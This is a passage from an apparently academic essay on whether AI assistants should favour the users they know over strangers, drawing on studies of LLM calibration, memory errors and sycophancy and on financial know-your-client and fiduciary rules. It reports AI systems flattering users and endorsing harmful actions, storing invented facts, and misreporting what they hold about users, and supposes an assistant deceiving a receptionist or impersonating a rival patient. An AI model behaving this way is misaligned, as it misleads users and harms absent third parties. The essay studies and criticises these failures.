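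Kelley's estimates are supposed to vary less than people's real needs do, so a narrow spread isn't always a mistake. With a reliability of 0.3, the standard deviation of the estimates is only 55 percent of that of the real needs. A cautious guess near the average is sensible when the assistant has to guess one stranger's need. But a clinic that used such guesses to predict how many patients would be desperate next week would expect hardly any, and an assistant that relied on them alone would rarely think a stranger needy enough to let him go first.

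The same flattening is harder to defend when models make predictions for whole countries. In *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) gave four models facts such as income, health and education for 64,000 people in 64 countries, and had the models predict each person's life satisfaction on a ten-point scale. The predictions were off by 1.57 to 1.80 points on average, compared with 1.37 for a simple regression. That difference can be as large as the effect of losing a job on life satisfaction. All the models did worst with people who rated their lives at 4 or below, the people a helper would most want to find.

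The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because the regression had learned from other people's answers to the same survey. Most of the models were also small, and newer ones may do better. But in *Simulating Public Opinion*, Miranda and Balbi (2025) found that two even smaller models, without any such training, predicted individuals on an American survey about as well as a trained statistical classifier and came closer to the overall distribution of opinion. The models probably had far more text to learn from about American voters than about life in Ethiopia.

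After allowing for people's circumstances, Pataranutaporn and colleagues found real differences between countries that ranged from 2.1 points below the United States to 1.0 point above it. The models predicted differences of no more than half a point for most countries. Given people's circumstances, they underestimated life satisfaction in Mexico, Colombia and Peru and overestimated it in Ethiopia, Iraq and Zimbabwe. With about 1,000 respondents in each country, a national average is so reliable that Kelley's formula would hardly pull it toward the world average, but the models' predictions looked like estimates based on only a handful of people in each country.

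The models also gave too much weight to education and too little to income and a sense of freedom. Satisfaction rises more with income in poor countries than in rich ones, but the models predicted almost the same rise in both. Someone who used them to decide where to donate would underestimate how much a donation could help the poorest. Adding research findings from neglected countries to the prompt improved the predictions substantially without closing the gap.

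Models can also be inaccurate about minorities within a country. *Beyond the Mean* (2026), a study of simulated beliefs about misinformation, found lower accuracy for some identity groups. But the errors don't always affect the same groups. Bickley reports that GPT-4 predicted experimental results somewhat better for Republicans, whereas Pew found that AI estimates represent Republicans less well. Research cited in *Population Fidelity* found that the groups a model favors change arbitrarily with the model and the topic, so a developer can't fix the problem with one correction.

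### Finding people in need from phones and satellites

Aid agencies have to estimate the needs of strangers on a large scale, and some now use data that people generate without being surveyed. *Poverty Mapping* (2026), a review, describes how Togo's emergency cash program, Novissi, used mobile phone records and machine learning to direct money during the COVID-19 pandemic. In Afghanistan, researchers tried to identify households eligible for a program for the very poorest. Combining phone and survey data, they reached an AUC of 0.78, meaning that the method would rank a random eligible household as poorer than a random ineligible one 78 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

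Researchers can estimate wealth from phone records because richer people use their phones differently. They survey some subscribers, train a model to predict the answers from calling patterns, and apply it to everyone else on the network. *Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data* (Aiken, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2026) reports results from four countries. The correlation between predicted and actual household wealth ranged from 0.20 in a rural province of Afghanistan to 0.59 in Togo. The correlation was about zero for income, at most 0.23 for mental health, and at most 0.17 for food security, so the phone data explained no more than 3 percent of the variation in food security between households. Phone records can therefore help identify people who have been poor for years, but they reveal little about who is hungry this week.

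The predictions were also better for a whole country than within its cities or its countryside. In Togo and Côte d'Ivoire, the correlation was 0.44 to 0.60 for the national samples, 0.33 to 0.51 for urban people and 0.32 to 0.37 for rural people. Aiken and colleagues say that satellite maps of poverty have the same weakness, since much of their accuracy comes from telling towns from villages. That distinction is enough to send aid to the countryside, but it doesn't help much in choosing between two neighbors.

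People without phones are missing from phone records, and they may well be among the poorest. *Enabling Humanitarian Applications with Targeted Differential Privacy* (2024) reports that 87 percent of men and 81 percent of women in poorer countries own phones. It also warns that phone records can reveal someone's religion, politics and sexual orientation, so people may lose some of their privacy when an agency uses these records to help them.

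Population-level knowledge best suits cash programs like Novissi, which only have to identify who is worst off. Knowing each recipient for a long time would add the least in these programs.

### How large the gap is

In the model of the nurse's hour, the woman's head start depended on the difference between the assistant's *r* for her and its *r* for the man. Peng and colleagues' correlations are a reasonable substitute for *r* because they measure how well a model tells people apart.

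Suppose *r* is 0.197 for the woman and 0.145 for the man, whose age and background the assistant has learned. With *s* at 10 and five ways of helping, her head start is 0.6 units. If the assistant knows nothing about him and his *r* is 0.080, her head start is 1.4 units. The figures for husbands and wives gave a head start of 5.0 units. In the original example the man's mean was 2 units higher than hers, which is more than 0.6 or 1.4, so he should now get the nurse in both cases.

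These figures probably understate what a good assistant can do in the areas it handles every week. Interviews and surveys raised the share of matched answers by more than 12 points in Park and colleagues' study, and better models may not remove that advantage. The gap stayed about as large when the researchers trained a model on other participants' answers to the same questions, which matched 62.2 percent with demographic facts and 75.2 percent with the interviews and surveys. The advantage should be greatest for ordinary tastes and opinions. It was absent in relatives' predictions about life support and small for the unusual preferences in PersonaMem-v2.

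The clinic has only one slot, so only the estimates of each patient's need matter. The assistant has little information about her and none about him, so it estimates her need at 59 and his at 50, which is a reason to take the slot for her. If the receptionist then adds that a nurse has spoken to him and rates his need at 90, and the assistant gives that rating a reliability of 0.5, its estimate of his need rises to 70 and the slot should go to him.

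## False beliefs about the user and about absent people

Kelley's formula gives a good estimate only if the assistant knows how reliable its information is. Suppose its file on the woman contains one relevant complaint and has a reliability of 0.3, but the assistant treats it as a long, consistent file with a reliability of 0.8. It would estimate her need at 74 instead of 59 and keep the Thursday slot for her, even after the nurse's rating had raised its estimate for the man to 70.

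### Calibration

*Calibration* is the match between how confident a system is and how often it is right. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a model that is 70 percent confident in every answer and right 70 percent of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can tell in advance which answers are wrong. Well-calibrated predictions can also be useless. A forecaster who announces a 30 percent chance of rain every morning, in a town where it rains on 30 percent of days, is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

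To measure calibration, researchers need to know how confident the model was in each answer and whether the answer was right. They can get the confidence from the probability the model gave to the words of its answer, ask the model for a percentage, or judge it from the hedging in the answer. Then they group the answers by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy.

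Suppose an assistant makes 100 predictions about which appointments its user will accept. It is 90 percent confident in 60 of them and gets 42 (70 percent) right. It is 60 percent confident in the other 40 and gets 24 (60 percent) right. Its confidence is 20 points too high in the first group and matches its accuracy in the second. The *expected calibration error* is the average of these gaps weighted by group size, or 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. At 90 percent confidence, the squared difference is 0.81 for a wrong prediction and 0.01 for a right one. Always predicting 50 percent gives a score of 0.25. Lower is better on both measures.

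### What overconfidence costs the other patient

Suppose the assistant in the model of the nurse's hour believes that *r*, the accuracy of its estimates, is 0.9 for the woman when it is really 0.3. With a mean of 20, *s* at 10 and five ways of helping, it expects her to gain 30.47 units, but she would gain only 23.49 on average. The man is sicker, with a mean of 26, and the assistant correctly puts its *r* for him at 0.2, so he would gain 28.33 on average. The assistant sends the nurse to the woman, which loses an average of 4.84 units of benefit.

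If the assistant had the right *r* for the woman, it would send the nurse to the man whenever his mean was above 21.16. The wrong *r* raises that threshold to 28.14, so a man whose mean lies between the two values loses the nurse because of a mistake about the woman.

Overconfidence does less damage if it applies to both patients. If the assistant believed its *r* was 0.9 for each, it would expect 30.47 for her and 36.47 for him, and it would rightly send the nurse to him. The stranger suffers when the assistant is more overconfident about its user than about him. The studies of couples suggest that familiarity makes people overconfident in this way.

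A language model doesn't normally calculate *r*, but if it takes its guesses about the woman at face value, it acts as though its *r* for her were close to 1.

### How sure models are about individual users

The preregistered study *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that current models, like people, are overconfident on average. In *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations*, Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026) tested whether this holds for predictions about particular people, using data from RTL.lu, a Luxembourg news site where readers can like or dislike each other's comments. A model saw between 3 and 72 of a reader's past reactions and predicted the next one.

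The larger of two small open models was right 53.6 percent of the time. Its average confidence was 75 percent when it was right and 72 percent when it was wrong, which hardly helped to tell good guesses from bad ones. Its expected calibration error was 0.20, and its Brier score of 0.29 was worse than the score from always predicting 50 percent. A rule based only on how often the reader had liked comments in the past was right 59 percent of the time, with a calibration error of 0.06. Always guessing "like" would have been right about as often, because 61 percent of all reactions were likes.

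Longer histories made the model more accurate but less confident, whereas people tend to grow more confident with familiarity. The smaller model was less accurate than the larger one but had a lower calibration error, so a more accurate model isn't necessarily better calibrated.

Training on the task fixed most of this. After Schwager and colleagues trained the larger model on 57,185 reactions from 3,247 other readers, it was right 75.8 percent of the time and its calibration error fell below 0.01. Its confidence now averaged 78 percent when it was right and 66 percent when it was wrong. The model had learned how confident to be in its guesses about the test readers from other people's reactions alone. The models were small, the comments were mostly in Luxembourgish, and the study left out the articles being commented on. One of Google's models reached 68.7 percent without extra training,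 but the researchers couldn't measure its calibration because Google doesn't release the probabilities.

Asking a model how sure it is may not help much. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) compared models' stated confidence in their recommendations with how often the recommended items existed in the catalog. Accuracy varied widely, but average confidence stayed between 67 and 86 out of 100 in every condition and depended more on the model than on the catalog. In one case, with a different prompt, Claude recommended a higher share of real items, but its stated confidence fell from 67 to 53. The study didn't test whether users would like the items, which is harder to check.

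Rahman and colleagues checked the accuracy of what models inferred about simulated users from the users' behavior rather than their explicit statements. GPT-5 made inferences only when it was highly confident, and 98 percent of them were correct. Qwen3 guessed more freely and was right 93 percent of the time. An assistant that guesses less will make fewer mistakes about its user, but it will also miss some of the unstated needs it was supposed to be better placed to know.

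### False and outdated entries

An assistant may also be sure of something false because its file is wrong. *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025), a survey, notes that agents may act on memories that are outdated, fabricated or mixed up with one another.

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *HaluMem*, measured errors in memory programs by giving them long conversations with invented users and comparing what they stored with a list of what they should have stored. None of the five programs whose entries the researchers could inspect scored above 62 percent for accuracy. Entries that matched something on the list scored between 82 and 92 percent, so most of the errors were in entries that matched nothing on it.

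Some of these additions started with the chatbot. In the test conversations, it sometimes mentioned something plausible but false, and the user didn't correct it. The program MemOS ignored only 45 percent of these remarks in the standard test and 29 percent in a version with more irrelevant material. Real users also leave remarks uncorrected. If the assistant wrote "I know mornings are hard for you" and the woman replied only to the rest of the message, the remark might end up in her file as if she had agreed with it.

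In the standard version, five of the six programs also missed more than half of the updates they should have made. MemOS missed 37 percent and did best on most measures, but some of the researchers work for the company that makes it. These are separate programs that developers can add to a model, so the figures may not hold for the memory built into ChatGPT or Claude.

*STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tests how AI models handle changes that users mention only indirectly. In one example, a user says that he enjoys cycling to work every day, and months later he mentions that he has broken his leg, but he never says that he has stopped cycling. The test has 400 such cases, each inside a long history of other conversations. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest, at 55.2 percent, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 15.7 percent.

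The results depended heavily on how the user asked. If the new remark concerned the same fact as the old one, such as where the user lived, Gemini, when asked directly, recognized in 92 percent of cases that the old fact no longer held. When a request took the old fact for granted, for example by asking for a bicycle maintenance plan "since" the user rides every day, Gemini objected only 30 percent of the time. If the change followed only indirectly from the new remark, as with the broken leg, it objected 14 percent of the time.

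Chao and colleagues also built a program that decides which old notes to retire when new information arrives. It raised GPT-4o-mini's score from 8.7 to 68 percent, which suggests that better design can prevent many of these errors. Even with this program, the model used the new fact in fewer than half of the cases where the request didn't hint at it.

### Hearing one side

People often have outdated beliefs about others but seldom about themselves. The woman may ask for a ground-floor hotel room for her mother months after her mother's hip has healed. *STALE* covers only facts about the user, but a model that accepts a false premise about the user is unlikely to question one about her mother.

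Most of what an assistant hears about other people comes from its user, including accounts of people the user has quarreled with. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested how models handle such accounts in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, where *sycophancy* means excessive agreement with users or flattery of them. They took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In every case, the community had voted that the poster was in the wrong. On average, eleven models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers said the poster was not in the wrong in 51 percent of the cases where they took a clear position.

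The voters had also read only the poster's side, and they could tell from his own words that he had behaved badly. The models read the same words, so missing information can't be the only reason for the models' leniency. The community's verdict isn't proof, however, because the other person might have told a different story, better or worse for the poster.

The community had ruled against the poster in every post, so the test can't show how often the models would wrongly blame someone the community had cleared. A comparison on about 3,000 general requests for advice is fairer in this respect, and the models also endorsed users' actions more often than human advisers did there. In the version of the study published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) report that the models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than humans did, even when users described deception or illegal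 acts.

An assistant can correct for one-sidedness if it knows how people usually describe themselves. Suppose patients who ask for an early appointment have an average need of 50 on the clinic's scale, but their accounts make it sound like 80. The woman's account sounds like 90. If the assistant took it at face value and gave it a reliability of 0.5, it would estimate her need at 70. But a typical account overstates the need by 30, so the assistant should treat hers as a signal of 60, which gives an estimate of 55. The man has told the assistant nothing, so his estimate stays at 50. If he had described his complaint, it would probably have sounded like 80.

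### Flattery and making amends

Cheng and colleagues also tested how flattery affects the people who receive it. In one experiment, 804 participants imagined themselves in a conflict in which the community had blamed the person asking, then read either a flattering reply or one that agreed with the community. In another, 800 participants discussed a real conflict of their own over eight rounds with a chatbot that the researchers had set up either to flatter or not to.

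Participants who were flattered rated themselves as more in the right (by 62 percent in the first experiment and 25 percent in the second) and were less willing to apologize, put things right or change their behavior (by 28 and 10 percent). This may be partly because the flattering chatbot was less likely to mention the other person or their point of view.

Participants answered on rating scales, and the researchers didn't observe whether anyone apologized. Both experiments compared flattering replies with replies that didn't flatter, so part of the difference may be due to candid replies making people more willing to apologize. Participants in the second experiment chose fairly minor conflicts, and nobody heard from the other people involved. The *Science* version reports three experiments with 2,405 participants and again finds that a single conversation with a flattering AI made people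 less willing to take responsibility.

A follow-up study, *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), suggests that the effects may extend to relationships in general, because people who get used to feeling understood without effort may find friends and relatives disappointing. The effects were not concentrated among people with weak social ties.

In these experiments, the user still decided whether to apologize, but an assistant that acts for its user can affect the other person directly. Suppose the woman pays for her brother's phone and tells the assistant to cancel his contract because he never answers her. If the assistant accepts her explanation and has the password, her brother loses his phone service, even if he didn't answer because he was in the hospital all week.

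### Invented facts about absent people

An assistant can also be wrong about people when its user has told it nothing false. In an example from *HaluMem*, a chatbot says it remembers how the user's friends Linda and Mark supported the user. The user thanks it and mentions Linda and Joseph, but the memory program stores Mark. In the standard version of the test, five of the six programs were less accurate about users' relationships than about users' traits. Supermemory, for example, scored 21 percent for relationships and 32 percent for traits.

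Dash and colleagues found a case in ChatGPT's notes where a user had asked it to give someone, apparently an invented character, a more interesting occupation than travel writer. ChatGPT then saved a note that this person was now creative director for a sustainable fashion brand. If one of the user's friends had the same name, nothing in the note would show that the job was fictional. Models also mix up real people, and in PersonaMem-v2 they were worse than chance at telling the user's own preferences from other people's.

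An assumption about what an absent person thinks is harder to detect. Because the other patient hasn't confirmed the Thursday slot, the woman's assistant might conclude that he doesn't much want it, that he would agree to wait, or that he is blocking a slot he won't use. But he may just be asking his employer for the morning off. The other explanations make it easier to give the woman what she asked for, so her assistant has a reason to prefer them.

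Another part of Cheng and colleagues' study comes closest to testing such assumptions. The researchers gave the models 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, including deception and damage to relationships, and the models endorsed 47 percent of those on which they took a clear position. Someone who approves of deceiving a friend may assume that the friend doesn't mind, won't suffer or deserved it, and the deceiver's own statement is poor evidence for any of these. But the researchers measured only whether the models approved, not what they assumed about the other person, and some of the actions harmed only the speaker.

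It is also much harder to check whether a model's beliefs about absent people are well calibrated. The readers in Luxembourg liked or disliked the next comment, which showed whether the model's guess had been right. Nobody records whether a man who lost an appointment would have agreed to wait, so developers have no answers to train on.

### Who can correct the mistake

The woman will notice many of her assistant's errors about her because they affect her. If it books appointments for the afternoon, she can tell it about her shifts, and both ChatGPT and Claude let users correct what they have stored.

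These controls are limited because a user who asks her assistant what information it has about her may get an incomplete answer. For *FORGETMENOT* (2026), researchers told commercial assistants personal facts, then used different kinds of questions to find out what the assistants had kept. Microsoft's Copilot denied having the user's date of birth when asked directly but revealed it in response to adversarial prompts.

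The man at the clinic has no account with the user's assistant, so he can't read its notes. He may never learn that an assistant made the call, and the receptionist will probably tell him only that the slot is gone. The user could correct a mistake about him, but she may know no more than the assistant does, or she may know better and prefer not to correct it.

The same is true of errors about the user that work in her favor. Suppose a year's file contains ten entries that understate her need and ten that overstate it. She notices the first kind when she fails to get an appointment, and she corrects eight of them. She has little reason to look for the second kind and corrects only two. That leaves two errors that understate her need and eight that overstate it, so most of the remaining errors put other people at a disadvantage, even though all of them are about her.

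Training on users' ratings could make this worse. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments rated the flattering replies about 9 percent higher in quality, trusted the flattering model more and were more willing to use it again. A developer who trained an assistant on such ratings would reward mistakes about absent people whenever those mistakes pleased the user.

### Whether the assistant should leave strangers alone

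A defender of partiality could draw the opposite conclusion, that if assistants are so often wrong about strangers, they should leave strangers alone and look after their own users.

This is right about unrequested help. Suppose that such help does 10 units of good for someone who wants it and 30 units of harm to someone who doesn't, for example by moving an appointment that he had arranged around his work. If the assistant is 95 percent sure that the woman would want the help but only 60 percent sure about the man, it can expect to do 8 units of good by helping her and 6 units of harm by helping him, so it should help only her. With these numbers, it would have to be more than 75 percent sure before helping anyone. Here the assistant's knowledge does justify doing more for the user, provided that its 95 percent is well calibrated.

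But the argument doesn't cover the Thursday slot. The man has asked about it, so he probably wants it, and leaving him alone would mean not taking it. When the user gains at a stranger's expense, not knowing how much the stranger will lose is a reason for more caution.

Ignorance about a stranger is sometimes a reason to refuse the user. Suppose the woman says that her neighbor is dealing drugs and asks the assistant to report him to his landlord. If she has misinterpreted his late visitors, he could lose his home, and the assistant hasn't heard his side. Goodin's rule that states must be more careful not to harm foreigners than their own citizens would lead to the same conclusion. The assistant could still help her record the dates and times of the noise that keeps her awake.

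## Professional rules that require knowing the client

Financial advisers have to find out a good deal about a client before recommending an investment. Regulators specify what to ask, what to do if the client won't answer, and what to record. An AI assistant, by contrast, can act with great confidence even when it knows little about its user.

### What a broker has to find out

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body under government supervision, writes and enforces rules for American brokers. FINRA's *2090. Know Your Customer* requires a firm to use reasonable diligence to know, and retain, the "essential facts" about every customer when opening and maintaining an account. Essential facts are those the firm needs to service the account, follow special instructions, comply with the law and understand who else may act for the customer. The rule refers only to persons,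 such as a trustee who places orders for someone else, but a broker that took orders from a customer's AI agent would have the same reason to check what the customer had authorized.

FINRA's *2111. Suitability* requires a broker who recommends an investment to have a reasonable basis to believe that it suits the customer, given her "investment profile". The profile includes her age, other investments, financial situation and needs, tax status, objectives, experience, time horizon, need for ready cash and tolerance for risk, plus anything else she discloses in connection with the recommendation. The broker can't disclaim this responsibility.

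Rule 2111 no longer covers most advice to ordinary investors, because a federal rule that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2019 applies instead. That rule, *Regulation best interest* in the online federal code (eCFR), lists the same facts about the customer but sets a stricter standard. The broker must act in the customer's best interest at the time of the recommendation and may not put its own interest ahead of the customer's. The firm must also disclose its costs and conflicts of interest, and eliminate sales contests for particular securities.

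### One fund and two customers

Suppose a fund pays well but doesn't let investors withdraw their money for seven years. Maya and Tom are both 45, earn the same salary and each have $40,000 to invest. Maya has another $60,000 in savings and is investing for her retirement in twenty years. Tom has no other savings and will owe $30,000 for his daughter's university fees next autumn.

If Maya is willing to take the risk and the fund's charges are reasonable, the broker may recommend the fund to her. Recommending it to Tom would break the rule, because he would need $30,000 while his money was locked up. The broker knows the fund equally well in both cases, so the difference comes only from what it knows about the customers.

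The broker must also understand the fund well enough to believe that it could suit at least some investors. The fund suits Maya, but that isn't enough to justify selling it to Tom. One good recommendation to Maya doesn't justify a long series of them either, because the rules require the broker to consider the series as a whole. If the broker had her buy and sell every month, each trade might look sensible while the fees used up her savings.

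### When the client doesn't answer

FINRA tells brokers that asking the customer for information is usually enough diligence. They may generally rely on her answers unless their questions were misleading, she shows clear signs of diminished capacity, or something suggests that the answers are wrong. They don't have to ask whether there is anything else they should know, though FINRA considers it better practice to learn as much as possible.

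Suppose Tom refuses to say what other savings he has. Kelley's formula would use the average for people like him, and a survey might show that most men of his age and income have some savings. But FINRA doesn't let a broker make assumptions about a fact that the customer has declined to provide. The broker may still recommend something if it knows enough about him otherwise. A fund that he could sell any day might be allowed, since his other savings would matter much less.

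The European Union's MiFID II directive is stricter on this point. An advisory firm must obtain information about the client's knowledge and experience, financial situation (including ability to bear losses) and objectives (including tolerance for risk). Without it, the firm must not recommend an investment. The firm must also give retail clients a written statement of how the advice fits their circumstances.

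American rules on records are looser in that Rule 2111 doesn't generally require a broker to write down why a recommendation was suitable. FINRA says in its guidance that a recommendation to buy shares in a large, established company generally wouldn't need a written explanation, but that it expects more evidence for more complex or risky investments. A broker who decides not to ask about one of the listed facts must still document the reason. With Regulation Best Interest, the SEC also required brokers to keep records of the information they collect from ordinary investors and provide to them.

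These rules would still apply if an AI agent acted without asking and gave no explicit advice. If a broker makes a trade without telling the customer, FINRA and the SEC treat the trade as an implicit recommendation, so it has to be suitable. But the duty would fall on the brokerage firm and its staff, not on the software. American and European regulators told firms in 2024 that their existing duties still apply when they use AI tools.

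### Targeted support

Learning about each client takes time, and someone has to pay for it. Mondaq's *Targeted Support And The Advice Gap* describes how Britain banned most commissions on retail investments at the end of 2012 and raised the standards for advisers. Advice improved but cost more to provide, and many firms came to concentrate on wealthier clients. *PS25/22* (2025), a policy statement from Britain's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, estimates that about 23 million people are poorly served by advice and guidance.

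Since 6 April 2026, the FCA's *Advice Guidance Boundary Review (Targeted Support) Instrument 2026* (2026) has let firms offer *targeted support*, in which a firm recommends an investment to someone because of the group she belongs to. This is close to a legal test of population-level knowledge, because it depends on whether facts about a kind of person are good enough to act on.

The firm first defines a "consumer segment", a group of people who share a financial need or objective and, where relevant, other characteristics. Some characteristics are necessary for membership and others rule a person out. The firm then writes a single "ready-made suggestion" for the segment and must have reasonable grounds to believe that it suits someone in that group. Before giving a client the suggestion, the firm must confirm that she has all the necessary characteristics and none of the excluding ones.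 With the suggestion, it must tell her which characteristics it used, that the recommendation isn't specific to her, and that it isn't based on a comprehensive review of her circumstances.

For example, a firm might suggest that savers in their thirties with £20,000 in cash and no debts put part of it in a low-cost fund. Savers with debts would not qualify, and neither would those planning to buy a house next year. The firm may make assumptions about the rest of their lives if these are reasonable and based on evidence about that type of person. An American broker may not make assumptions about a customer who has declined to give the information.

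The FCA also requires a segment to be detailed enough for the firm to judge whether the suggestion suits the people in it, but not so detailed that it amounts to a comprehensive review of one person. A firm that used a year of a client's records to define a segment containing only that client would be offering full advice without the duties that come with it.

The rules on when firms can make group suggestions fit the model of the nurse's hour fairly well. In one FCA example, clients hold a product when an equivalent one with lower fees is available. Almost all of them would gain from switching, so *s*, the spread in what helps different people, is low, and the firm might not need to know anything else about them. But a firm cannot use targeted support to recommend that someone combine her pensions, because the FCA thinks this requires a more individual assessment. Nor can it recommend a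 particular annuity, a product that turns savings into an income. It can recommend features to look for, but must then send the client to a public comparison service.

A firm may not give a client the suggestion for her segment if it knows, or ought to know, something about her that indicates that the suggestion may not suit her. If a client in a segment of savers mentions that she is about to leave her job, the firm has to consider this, and may ask more questions, move her to another segment or end the process. It doesn't have to search all its records, however. The FCA says that staff providing targeted support might reasonably not have access to details from a mortgage application several years earlier. If the firm suspects that information it uses is out of date, it has to check with the client, which some AI memory systems don't do.

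Firms were slow to take up targeted support at first. Professional Adviser's *FCA reveals 13 firms applied for targeted support authorisation* (2026) reported 13 applications by the start of July, up from seven in March. LBC's *Customers ‘to get more support to make informed decisions about their money’* reported that 19 firms had permission by December. Firms are willing to try the service, but these numbers don't measure whether its suggestions leave people better off, which the firms now have to monitor.

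In December 2026 the FCA also published rules for "limited scope advice", a service between targeted support and full advice. It will let a firm make a personal recommendation about one decision, such as how to invest a lump sum, after looking only at the circumstances that bear on it. LBC gives 2 June as the starting date, and COVER's *FCA limited scope advice to launch in 2027* (2026) reports an estimate that more than 200,000 people could use either this or a new form of ongoing advice. Across the FCA's range of services, firms now need to know more about the client as the recommendation becomes more personal.

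### Which comes first, the duty or the knowledge

Taking someone on as a client gives an adviser a duty to advise her well, and that duty requires the adviser to learn about her. When FINRA (2010) proposed its know-your-customer rule, it explained that the obligation would arise at the beginning of the relationship, when a broker may know almost nothing about the customer. The broker owes the same care to a new customer as to one of twenty years, but has more questions to ask the new one.

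Knowledge without the role doesn't create the duty. A broker may know her neighbor's debts and retirement plans from years of playing cards with him, but Rule 2111 doesn't oblige her to look after his money. Suppose she recommends the same shares to him and to another friend she knows equally well. The neighbor buys them through her firm, and the friend buys them elsewhere, so her firm earns nothing. According to FINRA, the suitability rule covers the recommendation to the neighbor and not the one to the friend. (A careful broker will treat both as customers, since she can't know in advance who will buy.)

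Two professionals with the same information about a client can also have different duties. The SEC's *IABD Staff Bulletin on Duty of Care 2* explains that an investment adviser's duty to a client covers the whole relationship, while Regulation Best Interest applies to a broker only when the broker makes a recommendation.

The British rules come closer to making a firm's knowledge of a client a source of duty, but they don't go that far. If a firm has reasonable grounds to think that its targeted support could address a client's situation, it may approach her without being asked. But the FCA says that the general duty it imposes on firms toward consumers doesn't require them to provide targeted support. A bank that can see from a client's account that she is losing money to inflation may therefore offer her this support but doesn't have to.

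Knowledge does create duties for someone who has already taken on the role. Once Tom's broker has heard about the university fees, it must stop recommending the seven-year fund to him, and a British firm that learns a fact that counts against its ready-made suggestion must withhold it. A firm that wants to collect enough detail to give individual advice has to accept the heavier duties of an adviser. But these rules determine what a firm may do for a client given what it knows about her, and none of them requires the firm to put a client it knows well ahead of one it knows less well.

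Professional rules support the idea that once an assistant has agreed to act for a user, it should get to know her. They give little support to the idea that it should favor her because it knows her. If the woman's assistant had no file, these rules would give it a reason to ask about her shifts and her tablets before calling the clinic.

### Fiduciary duties for AI developers

Some scholars want to extend such duties to AI assistants. A *fiduciary* is someone, such as a trustee or a lawyer, who has discretion over another person's important interests and must use it for that person's benefit. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange 2026) places fiduciary duties on the developer of an AI assistant, because the developer decides how the assistant behaves, what it remembers and when it changes, and users depend on those decisions but can't check them.

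Lange holds that a fiduciary duty arises when one party undertakes to act in another's interest and the other reasonably relies on it. Control over someone's interests isn't enough, since employers have that over their employees without being their fiduciaries. A developer can undertake to act in a user's interest by building an assistant that presents itself as attentive to her and on her side. A disclaimer in the terms of service wouldn't cancel that undertaking, just as a broker can't disclaim the duty of suitability.

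The duty of care then includes an obligation to know. If a developer could detect that long conversations are making some users delusional and doesn't look, it has failed in its duty even if it could not have prevented the harm. Lange acknowledges that a company has to watch its users more closely to find this out, which gives it more power over them. A court would ask whether the company's efforts were reasonable, and he wants outside reviewers, not the company, to judge what is feasible.

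Knowledge also seems to strengthen the duty in this account. The three signs of a strong undertaking are how much personal information the system invites its user to disclose, what the system is for, and how long people are meant to use it. All the fiduciary duties apply once an assistant crosses a threshold, and they become more demanding as these signs grow stronger. A general assistant that someone has used for months and entrusted with personal details would cross that threshold, so the clinic patient's assistant probably would too.

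But Lange counts her disclosures because they make her more dependent on the developer, not because they make the developer better at helping her. So a rival company that obtained a copy of her file would have to respect her privacy but would owe her none of these duties.

Before Lange, the legal scholar Jack Balkin suggested treating digital companies in general as "information fiduciaries". Lina Khan and David Pozen objected that such companies have a built-in conflict of interest, that nobody could enforce the duty at such a scale, and that the label might displace stronger regulation. Lange tries to avoid these objections by limiting his proposal to assistants that people use over long periods and that the developer hosts. He still concludes that a developer that trains its assistant to keep users engaged has a conflict of interest, whether or not anyone is harmed, and that it must stop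 the activity if it can't remove the conflict or keep it from influencing its decisions. Stopping would be drastic for a product whose training and revenue both depend on users coming back.

### Whether loyalty should be single-minded

Loyalty can protect a client from the professional's own interests and from those of third parties. Regulation Best Interest addresses the broker's own interests, such as earning a commission on the fund it recommends, and does not rank the customer above other members of the public. Lange's wider definition forbids a fiduciary from subordinating the beneficiary's interests to her own or to those of third parties.

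The wider version would clearly forbid the assistant's developer from taking the clinic's money to steer users toward unpopular afternoon slots. Its implications for the other patient are less clear. Read strictly, it would forbid the assistant from giving up the Thursday slot because he is sicker, unless the woman agreed. *AI Agents and the Law* comes close to this reading, while *AI loyalty* and Anthropic's constitution leave more room to consider the other patient's needs. Lange cites a framework by Gabriel and Keeling in which society is a party to alignment alongside the user, the developer and the AI system, but he takes no position on whether fiduciary duties extend to society.

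One good argument for the strict version depends on knowledge. If the woman expects her assistant to give away her place whenever she sounds less ill than someone else, she may stop telling it that her complaint is minor. She is more likely to be frank with an agent that is wholly on her side, and the agent can serve her better if it knows the truth. This is one reason people expect their lawyers to be loyal and discreet. But the assistant could use her candor to decide when to press her case and when to keep quiet, which would be worse for the man than an honest exchange between the two patients.

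Single-minded loyalty also assumes that someone else is looking after the other patient. If the same company makes both patients' assistants, it owes loyalty to both, and that loyalty can't settle who gets the appointment. Lawyers generally avoid this conflict by refusing to represent both sides of a dispute, but a company with hundreds of millions of users can't turn away everyone who might want the same appointment. Lange leaves conflicts between users for later work.

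If the man has no agent, he depends on the law to protect him from hers. Agency law gives him some protection, because a human agent who deceives or injures a third party is liable even if the principal ordered it. FINRA likewise says brokers are responsible for dealing fairly with "customers and others". An AI agent can't pay damages, so the user or the developer would have to answer for what it did.

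These duties would prevent the woman's assistant from falsely telling the receptionist that she has chest pains, or from impersonating the man to cancel his inquiry. They don't require it to consider the man's need when it asks for the slot, and know-your-client rules don't require it to find out what he needs, because they cover only clients.

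## The cost of learning about third parties and the duty to inquire

Know-your-client rules require a broker to ask questions, but only about the client. The woman's assistant could also ask about the other patient, since it is already talking to the receptionist. If its reason for favoring the woman is that it knows so little about the other patient, anyone defending that choice has to explain why it didn't ask.

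### What an answer is worth

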